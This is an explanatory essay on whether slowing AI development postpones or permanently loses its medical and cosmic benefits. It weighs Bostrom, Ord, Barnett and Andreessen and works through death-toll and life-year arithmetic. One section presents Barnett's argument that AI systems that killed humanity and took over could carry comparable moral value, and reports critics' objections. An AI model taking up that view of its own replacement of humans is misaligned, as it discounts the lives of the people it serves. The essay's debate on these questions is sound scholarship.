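# Whether slowing AI delays its benefits or loses them, and what is owed to people alive today

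## How slowing AI can postpone a benefit, deny it to some people, or end it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require human thought. Companies have made it much more capable in the 2020s, and many researchers expect it to speed up medicine, science and economic growth. Some of them also think that a capable enough system could escape human control and kill much or all of humanity, so people argue about whether to slow AI down. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reversed their title in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), writing that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically.

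People in this debate use "lost" to mean at least three different things, and some of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings. One invented example is enough to distinguish them.

### A cure that comes a year late

Suppose AI would have helped researchers finish a cure for a fatal kidney disease by January 2035. A slowdown, meaning any measure that slows AI progress or deployment, moves the date to January 2036 and changes nothing else.

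Humanity as a whole then goes without the cure for one year. From 2036 on, doctors prescribe the same pills they would have prescribed anyway, so the delay doesn't affect a man who falls ill in 2037. Later discoveries that build on this one may also come a year late. A gain that arrives later than it otherwise would have is a *postponed benefit*.

A woman of 58 who dies of the disease in October 2035, by contrast, never gets the cure. With it she might have lived to 85, in which case the twelve-month delay took 27 years from her. Those years are a *forfeited benefit*, a gain that a particular person never receives because they die, or suffer irreparable harm, before it arrives. For example, someone whose kidneys fail in 2035 and who survives on dialysis may get the pills in 2036 but never recover their kidney function. A longer delay, even one of ten years, would not have increased the woman's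 loss, but more people would have forfeited the benefit.

Suppose that a catastrophe kills everyone in 2035. Nobody gets the cure, including the man of 2037. The billions of people who never had kidney disease lose the years they would have lived even without AI, and there are no later generations to benefit. *Foreclosed benefits* are all the future gains that everyone loses because of extinction or another irreversible catastrophe.

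A one-year delay postpones a cure for humanity but denies it to the woman who dies before it arrives. It is easy to defend a claim about one of these effects by pointing to the other. "It will only come a year later" is true, but it doesn't help her. Much of the case for slowing AI rests on a third possibility, that the benefit ends for everyone. On this argument, we should accept a delay, and the loss of the benefit for some people, to lower the chance that everyone loses everything. A particular slowdown may or may not lower that chance. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Developers might carry on in secret or in less cooperative countries, or chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a dangerous leap once it ends.

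### What gets slowed

"Slowing AI" covers several measures, and they touch different benefits.

A government or a group of companies could slow the training of the most capable general models, which can do many kinds of work. (Training is the long computation that gives a model its abilities.) Models already on the market would stay in use, so a doctor who relies on one today would keep it. The slowdown would delay benefits that depend on models nobody has built yet. These include the largest hoped-for benefits, such as cures for diseases that no one now knows how to treat. They are also the most uncertain, because nobody can say which patients would have gained, or when.

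A company could also finish a model and release it later. Bostrom distinguishes the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as people across most intellectual work) could first be used from any extra wait that somebody chooses before deploying it. He thinks the first is hard to change much, because it depends largely on technical difficulty and competition, while the second may depend on a decision by a few company leaders or officials. Because the system already exists, the benefits delayed by a late release are nearer and easier to name. For example, hospitals or firms that would have started using it in spring start in autumn. Bostrom also expects a month of waiting to improve safety more at this stage than earlier, since researchers can test the real system.

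Limits can also apply to narrow medical and scientific tools, such as programs that read scans or propose molecules for drug trials. These tools help patients most directly and mostly carry the least risk of the catastrophe that people who want a slowdown fear, though Bostrom warns that specialised systems could also spread the ability to make new and more lethal biological weapons. Narrow tools also affect how long humanity can reasonably wait for general ones. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years, without AGI. A fifty-year wait for safer AGI would then carry a risk of death equal to less than ten years of waiting under present conditions, since five years at today's rate plus forty-five at a tenth of it is roughly equivalent to nine and a half years.

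A slowdown could make a long wait for general systems less harmful if it spares medical tools, and more harmful if it slows them too. Bostrom doesn't count on a medical breakthrough before AGI. He thinks one is more plausible if AGI is several decades off, and he notes that new treatments must get through long clinical trials and then spread around the world before death rates fall. These trials also complicate the example of the kidney cure, which assumed that a slowdown in AI delayed the cure by a full year. The *pass-through* is the share of a delay in AI capability that becomes a delay in what patients or consumers receive, and it can be less than 100%.

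Real policies rarely follow these boundaries. A tax on data centres, for example, applies to both chatbots and drug-discovery programs. Bostrom mentions such a tax, along with chip export restrictions and employment laws that make it harder to lay off workers. People may propose these policies for reasons unrelated to the timing of AGI, but all of them would probably slow AI a little.

How long a slowdown lasts depends a good deal on who imposes it. A leading company can use its lead to take extra precautions, but only until a competitor catches up, and Bostrom estimates that current leads are a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, possibly longer than it should. Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced worldwide ban carries the greatest risk of a permanent halt, because development could not continue anywhere.

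A ban could last indefinitely without anyone intending it to. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. When the launch date comes, people think "not today", and they think the same on the next date. Even without that weakness, the people with the power to decide may never be very old or very sick, and each new group of them may have good reasons to wait a few decades. Such a ban doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of loss. Humanity survives it and could in principle change its mind, so the benefits are not foreclosed in the strict sense. But everyone who dies under the ban loses them, and if it lasts long enough, that means everyone now alive.

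### Whose loss it is

How much weight to give these losses depends on moral views as well as facts. Philosophers distinguish two broad views, which differ on whose good counts and whether a year's delay matters much.

On the *person-affecting view*, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. In arguments about AI, and in Bostrom's use of the term, these are mostly the people who already exist. The woman of 58 counts, as does the man who will fall ill in 2037 if he is alive now. A child whose birth in 2050 depends on how events turn out does not count, or not in the same way. A year's delay matters a great deal on this view, because some of the people who count die during it and cannot be compensated later. Extinction is also terrible, because more than eight billion people would die early. But the generations who would then never exist are not among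 its victims, because their absence is not worse for anyone.

On the *impersonal view*, the good of everyone who might ever live matters, whoever they turn out to be. The woman still counts, but as one person among a number that could be enormous if humanity lasts. Delaying AI by a year would lose about one year of gains out of a very long run of years, while extinction would lose them all. People who hold this view therefore tend to treat a delay as a small loss, worth accepting if it makes foreclosure even somewhat less likely.

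Either group could favor speed or caution. Someone who cares only about existing people has reason to wait if they think the chance of catastrophe is high and that waiting would quickly reduce it, since a catastrophe would also kill the woman with kidney failure. Someone who takes the impersonal view may be in a hurry if they think the world is dangerous without advanced AI. Bostrom holds that humanity would still face some risk of extinction from other sources, and that this risk looks set to grow as new technologies appear. He adopts the person-affecting view for this paper and leaves the impersonal analysis to later work. Most people probably hold some mixture of the two views. Bostrom notes that an old man who would himself benefit from an early launch may still prefer a later one because he has a grandchild with many more years to lose.

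### Deaths in a year and in a day

On the person-affecting view, the number of people who die before a benefit arrives matters a lot. Death figures usually come from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects*, whose latest edition is from 2024. Our World in Data's *Number of deaths* (2024), which republishes the data, lists the next update for July 2027.

*How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023, with figures now running to 2025) uses UN data to put deaths in 2025 at 63 million and births at 132 million. That is about 172,600 deaths a day, or two every second, though it is a projection because the UN's estimates stop at 2023. People often cite the rounded figure of 170,000 a day, as Bostrom does. A separate count from the Global Burden of Disease study, a large international effort to measure what people die and suffer from, is slightly lower.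 *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates* puts deaths in 2023 at 60.1 million (about 165,000 a day), including 4.67 million children under five. The difference of about 8,000 a day is too small to affect any argument about AI. Ritchie and Mathieu report that as the world ages, annual deaths should keep rising for decades until they match births, so a year's delay in the 2040s would span more deaths than a year's delay now.

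These are deaths from every cause, including wars, road accidents and diseases that already have a cure. A delay can account for only some of them, namely those that the benefit would have prevented had it arrived earlier.

Diseases of later life cause a large share of all deaths, though how large depends on the definition. *Partial cellular reprogramming*, a review article on a possible rejuvenation technology, attributes more than two-thirds of the world's yearly deaths to four groups of age-associated disease: cardiovascular disease, cancer, respiratory disease and diabetes. On the UN's figure for total deaths, that would be more than 115,000 deaths a day. WHO's *The Global Health Observatory* uses a broader category, noncommunicable diseases, and attributes over 43 million deaths to them in 2021, three-quarters of all deaths not related to the pandemic. Neither figure is a count of deaths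 from old age. About 18 million of the people in WHO's figure died before they were 70, and 82 per cent of those lived in low- and middle-income countries.

Other researchers measure disease burden, which adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with disability. Their percentages shouldn't be read as shares of deaths, because a child's death adds far more to the burden than the death of someone of 85. In *Measuring population ageing*, Chang, Skirbekk and colleagues (2019) identified 92 diseases that become steeply more common with age. These made up 51.3 per cent of the burden among adults over 25 in 2017. In *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*, Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues (2026) sorted 304 diseases and injuries by the ages at which they do most harm. The group whose burden keeps rising with age made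 up just over two-fifths of the burden at all ages in 2023, up from about a quarter in 1990. The grouping is statistical, and the researchers warn that it doesn't imply a single ageing process that a drug could switch off.

Ashwin and colleagues also estimated the effect of eliminating each group of diseases. Ending all infant diseases would add 3.3 years to global life expectancy. Ending all aging-related diseases, a case they call extreme and unrealistic, would add 17.4 years and raise it past 90. Average lifespans would still not reach centuries, because old people would continue to die of infections and other causes. But remaining life expectancy at age 70 would rise by 125 per cent. An average 70-year-old who died just before the cures arrived would lose all of those extra years, while a ten-year-old who got the cures a year late, and stayed healthy in the meantime, would lose almost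 nothing.

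## Nick Bostrom's 2003 calculation of the cost of delay, and Matthew Barnett's reply

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated what humanity loses for each year that it delays advanced technology, above all the technology for settling other star systems, if everyone who might ever live counts. He wrote the paper more than twenty years before he asked when to launch superintelligence, and it barely discusses AI. But people who want to slow AI down often rely on its argument, and Matthew Barnett, who wants to speed AI up, thinks they are not entitled to use it.

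### Lives lost per second

Stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the energy. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people living good lives, so whatever radiates into empty space before humanity arrives is permanently lost. Bostrom estimated how many lives the lost energy could have supported. He counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumed it contains about ten trillion stars.

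Bostrom's larger estimate assumes that future people could be minds running on computers. A star with a planet-sized computer around it might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and he estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer. Each star could then run 10²⁵ minds at once, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer for every second. His smaller estimate assumes ordinary biological people, ten billion per star, and gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives per second of delay.

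Bostrom says that the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge. But he must assume that the lives would be worth living and that it is good for more such lives to exist. This is a clear case of the impersonal view, since the people who lose from delay never exist. Taken alone, this reasoning seems to make speed the most important cause, because someone who brought space settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity.

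### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom then argues that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. If the future runs for a billion years, a one-year delay wastes a billionth of it, while extinction destroys all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a hundredth of that future, or ten million years of delay.

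Let *p* be the chance that humanity survives to enjoy its future, *T* the length of that future in years, and Δ the amount by which a wait of *D* years raises *p*. Going ahead now gives *pT* good years on average, and waiting gives (*p* + Δ)(*T* − *D*). Waiting is better if *D* is less than Δ*T*/(*p* + Δ). With *T* at a billion, *p* at 0.9 and Δ at 0.01, the longest worthwhile wait is about 11 million years. With the same *T* and *p*, a one-year wait is worthwhile even if it raises the chance of survival by only one in a billion.

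Bostrom therefore advises utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, to minimise existential risk, meaning the risk of an outcome that wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential.

By the same calculation, a slowdown counts as harmful if it makes extinction even slightly more likely. If a pause drives AI development into secrecy and raises the risk of extinction by one in a million, it does as much harm as a thousand-year delay. On this view, the length of a slowdown hardly matters compared with its effect on the risk. Bostrom's 2003 paper can't show whether a slowdown would raise or lower the risk, because it takes the reduction as given.

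The calculation also assumes that a good life counts equally whenever it occurs. Economists often discount the future, giving later benefits less weight. At a constant discount rate of 1 per cent a year, an endless steady future is worth as much as a hundred years at full weight, and delaying it by a year reduces its value by about 1 per cent. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would then justify one year of delay rather than ten million. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, rejects such discounting. He cites experiments in which people cared little about when a benefit arrived if it went to somebody else, and he sees strong moral reasons to treat people equally whenever they live.

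### What humanity can't get back

Even humanity as a whole permanently loses something when it waits, including the starlight that Bostrom counts as wasted and the galaxies that drift out of reach. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) describes the limits on what a spacefaring civilisation could ever affect. Because space is expanding, the most distant galaxies that humanity could still reach today will be out of reach if it sets off later. The reachable region holds about 20 billion galaxies, and *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) puts the loss at "about one part in five billion" a year, or about four galaxies.

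Four galaxies a year is a tiny share of what remains. A one-in-five-billion chance of extinction would do the same damage as a year's delay, so on this measure one percentage point of risk is equivalent to 50 million years of delay. Other assumptions make the loss larger. If arriving earlier means collecting starlight for longer, the yearly loss is about four parts in a billion for a settled region with a radius of a billion light years. If rival civilisations are also expanding, start about a billion light years apart and keep whatever they reach first, a year's delay loses about one part in 300 million. These are rough estimates, but no realistic change to them would bring the loss near 1 per cent a year.

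Other dangers during the wait could do much more harm. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord cites fossil evidence that natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes have less than a one in 1,000 chance per century of ending humanity. That is at most one in 100,000 per year, which could still be up to 50,000 times the yearly loss from receding galaxies. Someone who holds the impersonal view has a reason to hurry if advanced AI would protect humanity from these dangers. Ord doubts that natural risks are large enough to support a case for faster progress. He thinks the risks people create are larger, and that progress seems to be adding to them.

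### Whether the end date moves too

Bostrom treats a year's delay as the loss of the future's final year, which assumes that the delay does not change when the future ends. Ord's 2024 essay questions this assumption.

On a graph of how well humanity is doing each year, the area under the curve is the total value of the future. If all kinds of progress, in science, wealth, institutions and morals, came a year earlier, the whole curve would shift one year to the left. If humanity's end date is fixed, for example because the sun burns out, people would skip one year at today's standard and gain one at the final standard. The net gain would be *v*₁ − *v*₀, where *v*₀ is the value of a year now and *v*₁ is the value of the last year. That gain could be large if life keeps getting better, but it doesn't grow with the length of the future.

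But progress might also bring humanity's end closer. If humanity invents a weapon that soon destroys it, for example, an earlier invention means an earlier end. People skip a year at today's standard and get nothing back, so they lose *v*₀. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. You reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer song.

Ord notes that delaying progress has the opposite effect to advancing it. Suppose the last year of human history will be ten times as good as this one. If the end date is fixed, a year's delay loses nine times the value of this year. If the end date moves with progress, the delay gains one more year as good as this one. A delay therefore loses value on average if there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the end date is fixed. Ord mentions the same 10 per cent and calls this argument a promising way to show that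 advancing progress still has positive expected value. He doesn't claim to know whether the end date is more likely to be fixed or to move with progress.

Delaying AI would also delay any catastrophe it caused. If a system is going to kill everyone, building it a year later gives more than eight billion people another year of life, even if researchers learn nothing in the meantime. If the system would have been safe, waiting a year only postpones its benefits. A pause that doesn't make AI safer can therefore still be worthwhile, but only if disaster is very likely. In the example above, the chance would have to be over 90 per cent.

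Slowing AI also differs from delaying everything by a year, because laws, institutions and other sciences would carry on, and AI would arrive in a somewhat different world. Ord uses the term "differential progress" for advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. He thinks that if faster progress of every kind turned out to be harmful, the answer might be to speed up moral and institutional progress and perhaps to delay technology. Whether slowing AI would let moral and institutional progress gain on technology depends on how people used the time.

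### If only the living count

Near the end of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom asks what changes on a person-affecting view, which does not count the trillions of people who might one day live in space.

Bostrom considers two possibilities. The first is that nobody alive in 2003 will survive long enough to benefit from space settlement. Extinction would then take about 40 years on average from each of the six billion people alive that year, or about 240 billion years of life. Bostrom compares this loss to other great ongoing tragedies such as poverty and disease. Preventing extinction would be very important, but it wouldn't automatically outrank everything else.

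Alternatively, some people alive today may live to see it if researchers learn to stop or reverse ageing. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of that below about 1 per cent, because people are bad at forecasting technology. Even a 1 per cent chance of a vastly longer and better life could be worth more than the 40 ordinary years. He admits that this depends on whether extra years and resources keep making people better off, and points out that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money.

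Speed matters again for a person-affecting utilitarian, who has to weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe kills everyone. Bostrom modelled this trade-off in detail only in 2026. "Astronomical Waste", the 2003 paper that people cite for putting safety above everything, therefore supports that priority without qualification only on the impersonal view.

The two views differ greatly on how much is lost with each year of delay. About 63 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, just under 0.8 per cent. If AI's benefits go only to those who live to see them, each year of delay removes that share of the recipients. This is close to the yearly loss implied by a 1 per cent discount rate, and millions of times larger than the share of galaxies humanity loses with each year of delay, which is one part in five billion.

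### Who gets born

The person-affecting view has an odd consequence, which Bostrom mentions only in a footnote. Who is born depends on which sperm fertilises which egg, and therefore on the exact moment of conception. A policy that changes the pace of technology also changes jobs, journeys and daily routines, and so changes when couples conceive. After some time, the children born are different people from those who would have been born under another policy. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

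Suppose a slowdown moves a cure for a childhood cancer from 2045 to 2055, and a girl born in 2046 dies of the disease in 2050. Without the slowdown she would very probably never have been born. The delay can't have made her worse off, so on a strict person-affecting view it did her no harm. By the same argument, people born after a reckless AI launch, into a damaged but bearable world, couldn't say that caution would have been better for them.

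This limits the case for speed more than its supporters usually admit. By late 2031 every child under five will have been born after today. Someone who decides now and counts only people who already exist has to give almost no weight to young children who die after that because a cure came late, but would count a 60-year-old who dies of heart disease in 2040. Most people would probably want to count both, which means giving some weight to people who don't exist yet.

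### A future run by AI

Barnett addresses his objection to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. As he describes it, they usually argue that extinction would destroy nearly all future value, so reducing its probability matters more than speed. Because delaying AI reduces that probability, they conclude that delay is worth almost any loss to people alive today. His objection to this impersonal case begins with what would be left after a catastrophe.

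Barnett thinks this reasoning works for an asteroid but not for AI. A large enough asteroid would leave a dead planet. An AI system able to kill everyone would still exist afterwards, and it and its successors could build a civilisation and settle the galaxy. If they had experiences or preferences that mattered morally, the galaxy's resources would not be wasted. The killing would be a disaster for the eight billion people who died, but it wouldn't mean the loss of 10²³ lives. Barnett concludes that people who still see it as an astronomical loss must be assuming that AI successors would have little value, or else be putting the human species first for its own sake. He accepts that someone could argue that AIs won't be conscious, or will have bad values, but he says effective altruists rarely do so in any detail.

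Bostrom's definition of existential risk doesn't settle the matter. It covers the end of intelligent life originating on Earth, which AI successors might prevent, but it also covers a drastic loss of potential, such as a galaxy full of machines that feel nothing.

Barnett's argument also depends on AI successors being worth almost exactly as much as humans. If a future run by AI were 90 per cent as good as one run by people, a takeover would lose a tenth of the value of a billion-year future, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would still be worth a million years of delay. If it were 99.9 per cent as good, the same reduction would be worth 10,000 years. Barnett answers that nobody knows which future would be better, so the two should count as equal until there is evidence. People who replied to him online attacked this step in particular.

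One commenter said that the comparable worth of an AI civilisation is a strong claim, and that Barnett can't shift the burden of proof to those who doubt it by calling them speciesist. Another argued that humans' descendants will probably care about most of the same things as humans today, because they share genes and culture, while nothing guarantees this for an AI, so a world shaped by an AI's goals will probably be worse by human standards. Barnett replied that future AIs won't be random minds, because people will train them on human data. He also pointed out that every generation dies and hands the world to people who don't entirely share its values.

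The commenters' argument is stronger, at least for the kind of AI that people fear. An AI that killed eight billion people against their wishes would have shown how far its values are from theirs. Uncertainty is also a reason to wait, because people can hand control to AI later but can't undo their own extinction. But Barnett has also argued that if AI will eventually run the world, a delay matters much only if it permanently improves the kind of AI that does so, because merely postponing the handover achieves little on the scale of billions of years. He doubts that anyone can predict such lasting effects, given that experts disagree about what a housing law will do in twenty years.

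The long-run effects of extinction are easier to predict than most, because if everybody dies this century, nobody will be alive in a million years. Ord points out that an existential catastrophe could happen within our lifetimes, that it would rule out recovery, and that people could act together to prevent it. It is more difficult to predict whether a particular delay would prevent extinction, and Barnett's scepticism is harder to dismiss on that point.

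### One per cent against 8.3 per cent

Barnett bases his case for speed on behalf of people alive today on a calculation. If AI has a 2 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and a ten-year pause would halve it, the pause removes one percentage point of risk. About 68 million people a year would die during the pause, a total of 680 million, or 8.3 per cent of everyone alive. Barnett assumes that AI-driven medicine could have saved them. For the average person, the pause would therefore remove a 1 per cent chance of death from AI and add an 8.3 per cent chance of death from ageing and disease.

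With 8.2 billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 82 million expected deaths. So on Barnett's numbers the pause would lead to about eight times as many deaths as it prevented. The assumption that AI would save everyone favours his argument, but his conclusion holds as long as AI would have prevented more than about 12 per cent of the deaths. A two-year pause that halved the risk would also lead to more deaths than it prevented, though narrowly.

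Counting deaths treats a man of 85 and a girl of five alike, but most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would also kill the young. Life-years account for this difference. Each person who dies during a pause loses the extra years AI would have given them, taken as an average that counts zero for anyone it couldn't help. In an extinction, each person loses 40 years by Bostrom's figure, plus the extra years AI would eventually have given them.

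| Average extra years from AI per person | Life-years lost to a ten-year pause | Life-years saved by one point less risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 billion | 3.4 billion |
| 5 | 3.4 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 10 | 6.8 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 50 | 34 billion | 7.4 billion |
| 1,000 | 680 billion | 85 billion |

The pause saves as many life-years as it loses if AI would extend lives by about five and a half years. Including the benefit of postponing the remaining 1 per cent risk by ten years raises that break-even point to about seven. Barnett's example therefore favours the pause if AI's medical gains are modest. If AI would let people live for centuries, the ratio goes back to about eight to one against the pause. With the 17.4 years that Ashwin and colleagues estimated for an end to every ageing-related disease, the pause loses about two and a half times as many life-years as it saves.

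The result depends even more on the assumed one-point cut in risk. A ten-year pause that cut the risk by more than 8.3 points would save more lives than it lost, and more life-years too, however good the medicine. If the medicine added 17.4 years per person, a cut of about two and a half points would be enough to save more life-years than the pause lost.

Barnett accepts that his case depends on a low risk of AI wiping out humanity. He says that delay would be rational for anyone who thinks that outcome probable, and that speeding up looks like the better personal choice for people who put the risk below about 15 per cent. He says a one-year delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points would clearly be worthwhile. He favours speed because he thinks the risk is very low and delay would barely reduce it. In his view, aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them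 widely and fixed what went wrong. One reader replied that this is a reason to go at a pace people can adapt to, and that adapting is harder when change is very fast.

The commenter whose numbers Barnett had borrowed objected to how he used them. The figure came from an old post, where it was a lower bound that almost anyone could accept. The commenter thought a pause would cut the risk by notably more than one percentage point a year, but agreed that pausing would be a mistake if the reduction were smaller and future lives were given no weight. The two agreed on how to do the calculation but disagreed about the size of the reduction, which neither could measure.

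They also disagreed about whose death to consider. The commenter was in their mid-twenties and thought they had little to lose by waiting. Barnett replied that an American man of 25 has about a 4.3 per cent chance of dying before 45, close to his own estimate of the chance that AI will kill him in the next twenty years, and asked whether the commenter had any old relatives. The commenter then used an AI research tool to estimate their personal risk, which came out at 1.5 to 3 per cent over twenty years, with only 0.5 to 1 percentage point of that from chronic illness, where AI would help most. That is weak evidence, but it illustrates why an average of 8.3 per cent over ten years describes hardly anyone, since the risk is much lower for the young and much higher for the very old.

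The commenter also valued humanity's survival for its own sake, without being a strict utilitarian. Surprisingly little of this value is enough to reverse Barnett's result. In his calculation, a pause loses about 600 million more lives than it saves. For a one-percentage-point cut in risk to make up the difference, someone would have to value the continuation of humanity at about 60 billion lives, on top of the people now living. That is about 450 years' worth of children at 132 million births a year. Someone could reach that figure without caring about distant galaxies, but they would have to count people who will never be born as a loss and think that AI successors wouldn't make up for them.

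Barnett doubts that most people care that much about extinction. He imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive gets a hundred years of utopia, then dies painlessly, and aliens take over. In the other, everyone alive has two hellish years before new humans replace them. He expects most people to choose utopia. They probably would, but with a century of happiness set against two years of misery, their choice wouldn't show how much they care about extinction when the difference to their own lives is smaller. Finding out what people alive today want from AI would take surveys.

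Some of Barnett's critics suggest avoiding the choice by slowing general-purpose AI while speeding up narrow scientific tools such as AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Barnett expects such tools to do much less for health than general systems that can stand in for human workers. He says more money for medical research in 1925 wouldn't have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners depended on industries that didn't exist yet, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. He thinks curing cancer or reversing ageing will need the same broad progress across the economy, and that the general agents most able to deliver it are also the ones people fear.

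## Marc Andreessen's claim that slowing AI kills, and the death toll of a year's delay

Barnett weighs the deaths that would occur during a pause against a lower risk of extinction. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the technology venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), goes further. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that when people prevent the existence of an AI that could have saved someone, the death is "a form of murder".

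Andreessen's long essay about markets, energy and growth has one short paragraph on medicine. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and thinks medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together on cures. He believes AI can fix scores of common causes of death, including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He doesn't estimate how many people AI would save, or when. Elsewhere he attacks the Precautionary Principle, roughly the idea of restricting a possibly dangerous technology until there is good evidence that it is safe. He also lists "existential risk" among the names of what he sees as a sixty-year campaign against technology and life.

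The essay reached policymakers. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Andreessen had the ear of Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, and would be a star guest at Schumer's next expert forum on AI. The argument is still in use. After Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026, a columnist wrote in Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching Its Full Potential in Healthcare?* (2026) that holding back all medical AI could cause real harm to patients, but didn't mention murder or give a death toll.

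### The argument in steps

Andreessen's two sentences contain an argument with several premises:

1. Advanced AI would prevent deaths that people could not prevent without it.
2. Any slowdown of AI makes this protection arrive later.
3. While they wait, some people die whom the protection would have saved.
4. So any slowdown of AI costs lives.
5. Costing lives by keeping a life-saving technology from existing is a form of murder.
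6. So slowing AI is a form of murder.

Some of the people who most want to slow AI down accept that AI could prevent a great many deaths. An essay in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence says the world should ideally move a lot more slowly on powerful AI, but also that nearly all deaths are "in some sense" preventable with advanced enough technology. On this view, anyone who expected a cure for cancer by 2200 should see a good chance of one within years of the first AI systems that can do the research work of humans. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that smarter-than-human AI could cure diseases of ageing much faster. They grant that a delay would then mean more deaths, if not for their view that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people".

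The word "any" in "any deceleration" is harder to defend, because a limit on training new general models would leave existing medical tools in use. The Townhall columnist counts 1,614 medical devices using AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by June 2026. The column also mentions an OpenAI case study in which researchers used a general-purpose model to look for antibiotics, and such a limit could slow that kind of work.

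### What critics said in 2023

Reviewers mostly objected to how Andreessen described his opponents. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* called them a straw man, because most critics of technology companies like technology but disagree about how to use it. A Fortune writer (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, though he allowed that a few people, such as Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, see no good use for generative AI at all. The blog post *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* objected that his absolutist framing left no room for disagreement or fact-checking.

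Fortune's question about medicine is a weaker reply than it seems. If cures would have come from general AI systems, restricting those systems for other reasons would slow medicine even if nobody called for that. Barnett thinks most cures would come from such systems. The Fortune writer also asked about the lives that AI could end, and Andreessen has no answer to that. His argument works only if a slowdown would not prevent a comparable number of deaths, and he never argues that it wouldn't.

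The 404 Media reporter also pointed out that venture capitalists like Andreessen stand to gain most from a narrow debate about AI. Brian Merchant, who wrote a history of the Luddites (English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s), told the site that people don't want Google to disappear but want more say in how such technologies affect their lives. Andreessen's essay partly addresses the question of who gains by citing the economist William Nordhaus, who found that inventors keep only about 2 per cent of the value their technology creates, while the rest goes to the public. Andreessen's financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to check his numbers, and he gives none for deaths.

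Even if slowing AI "costs lives", whether it is "murder" is a moral question that a death toll cannot settle. In an online argument about Bostrom's paper, one person wrote that most people would blame a patient's death on the disease rather than on whoever had slowed science down. Another replied that if they died of cancer after somebody had stopped a cure from being developed, that person would have harmed them, whatever anyone called the loss.

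The second commenter has a point. There is a moral difference between failing to send a lifeboat and turning back one that somebody else has sent, and a government that bans AI development is turning one back. But we would judge a man who turned back a lifeboat very differently if he had good reason to believe it carried a bomb. Murder also normally involves intent to kill, and people who want to slow AI down mostly intend to save lives. If their mistake would still count as murder, so would the mistake of someone who hurried AI along and got everyone killed.

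### How to calculate a death toll

Suppose that AI medicine prevents one million deaths in its first year, two million in its second, and so on up to ten million in its tenth year and every year after that. If all of this happens a year later, one million more people die in each of the first ten years from the original start date. From the eleventh year on, the number of deaths is the same either way. The delay causes ten million more deaths in total, although AI medicine would have prevented only one million in its first year.

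The same holds for any gradual rise to a steady level. If *B*(*t*) is the number of deaths prevented in year *t*, and it climbs from zero to a mature level *B**, a delay of *d* years replaces *B*(*t*) with *B*(*t* − *d*). The total loss is the area between the two curves, which is *d* × *B** whatever the shape of the climb. The mature yearly benefit can then be broken into parts:

toll = years of delay × deaths per year × share preventable × pass-through × probability

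The share preventable is the share of all deaths that mature AI medicine would prevent and ordinary medical progress would not. Pass-through depends mainly on how much of the time a treatment takes to reach patients is spent on trials, approval and manufacturing. The probability is the chance that such medicine comes at all, allowing for the possibilities that AI disappoints or kills everyone first.

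The deaths in this calculation happen after the pause, while the treatments are spreading. If mature AI medicine was going to arrive in the 2040s, a woman who dies of heart failure during a one-year pause in 2027 would have died without the pause too. It is therefore wrong to blame today's pause for the deaths of the roughly 170,000 people who died today, even when the yearly number is about right.

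Statistics Times (2025), which republishes United Nations data, puts deaths in 2024 at 62.39 million. Starting from 62 million a year, a one-year delay costs:

| Share of deaths preventable | Pass-through | Toll if the medicine is certain to come | Toll if the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 62 million | 31 million |
| 30% | 100% | 18.6 million | 9.3 million |
| 30% | 50% | 9.3 million | 4.7 million |
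| 5% | 50% | 1.6 million | 0.8 million |

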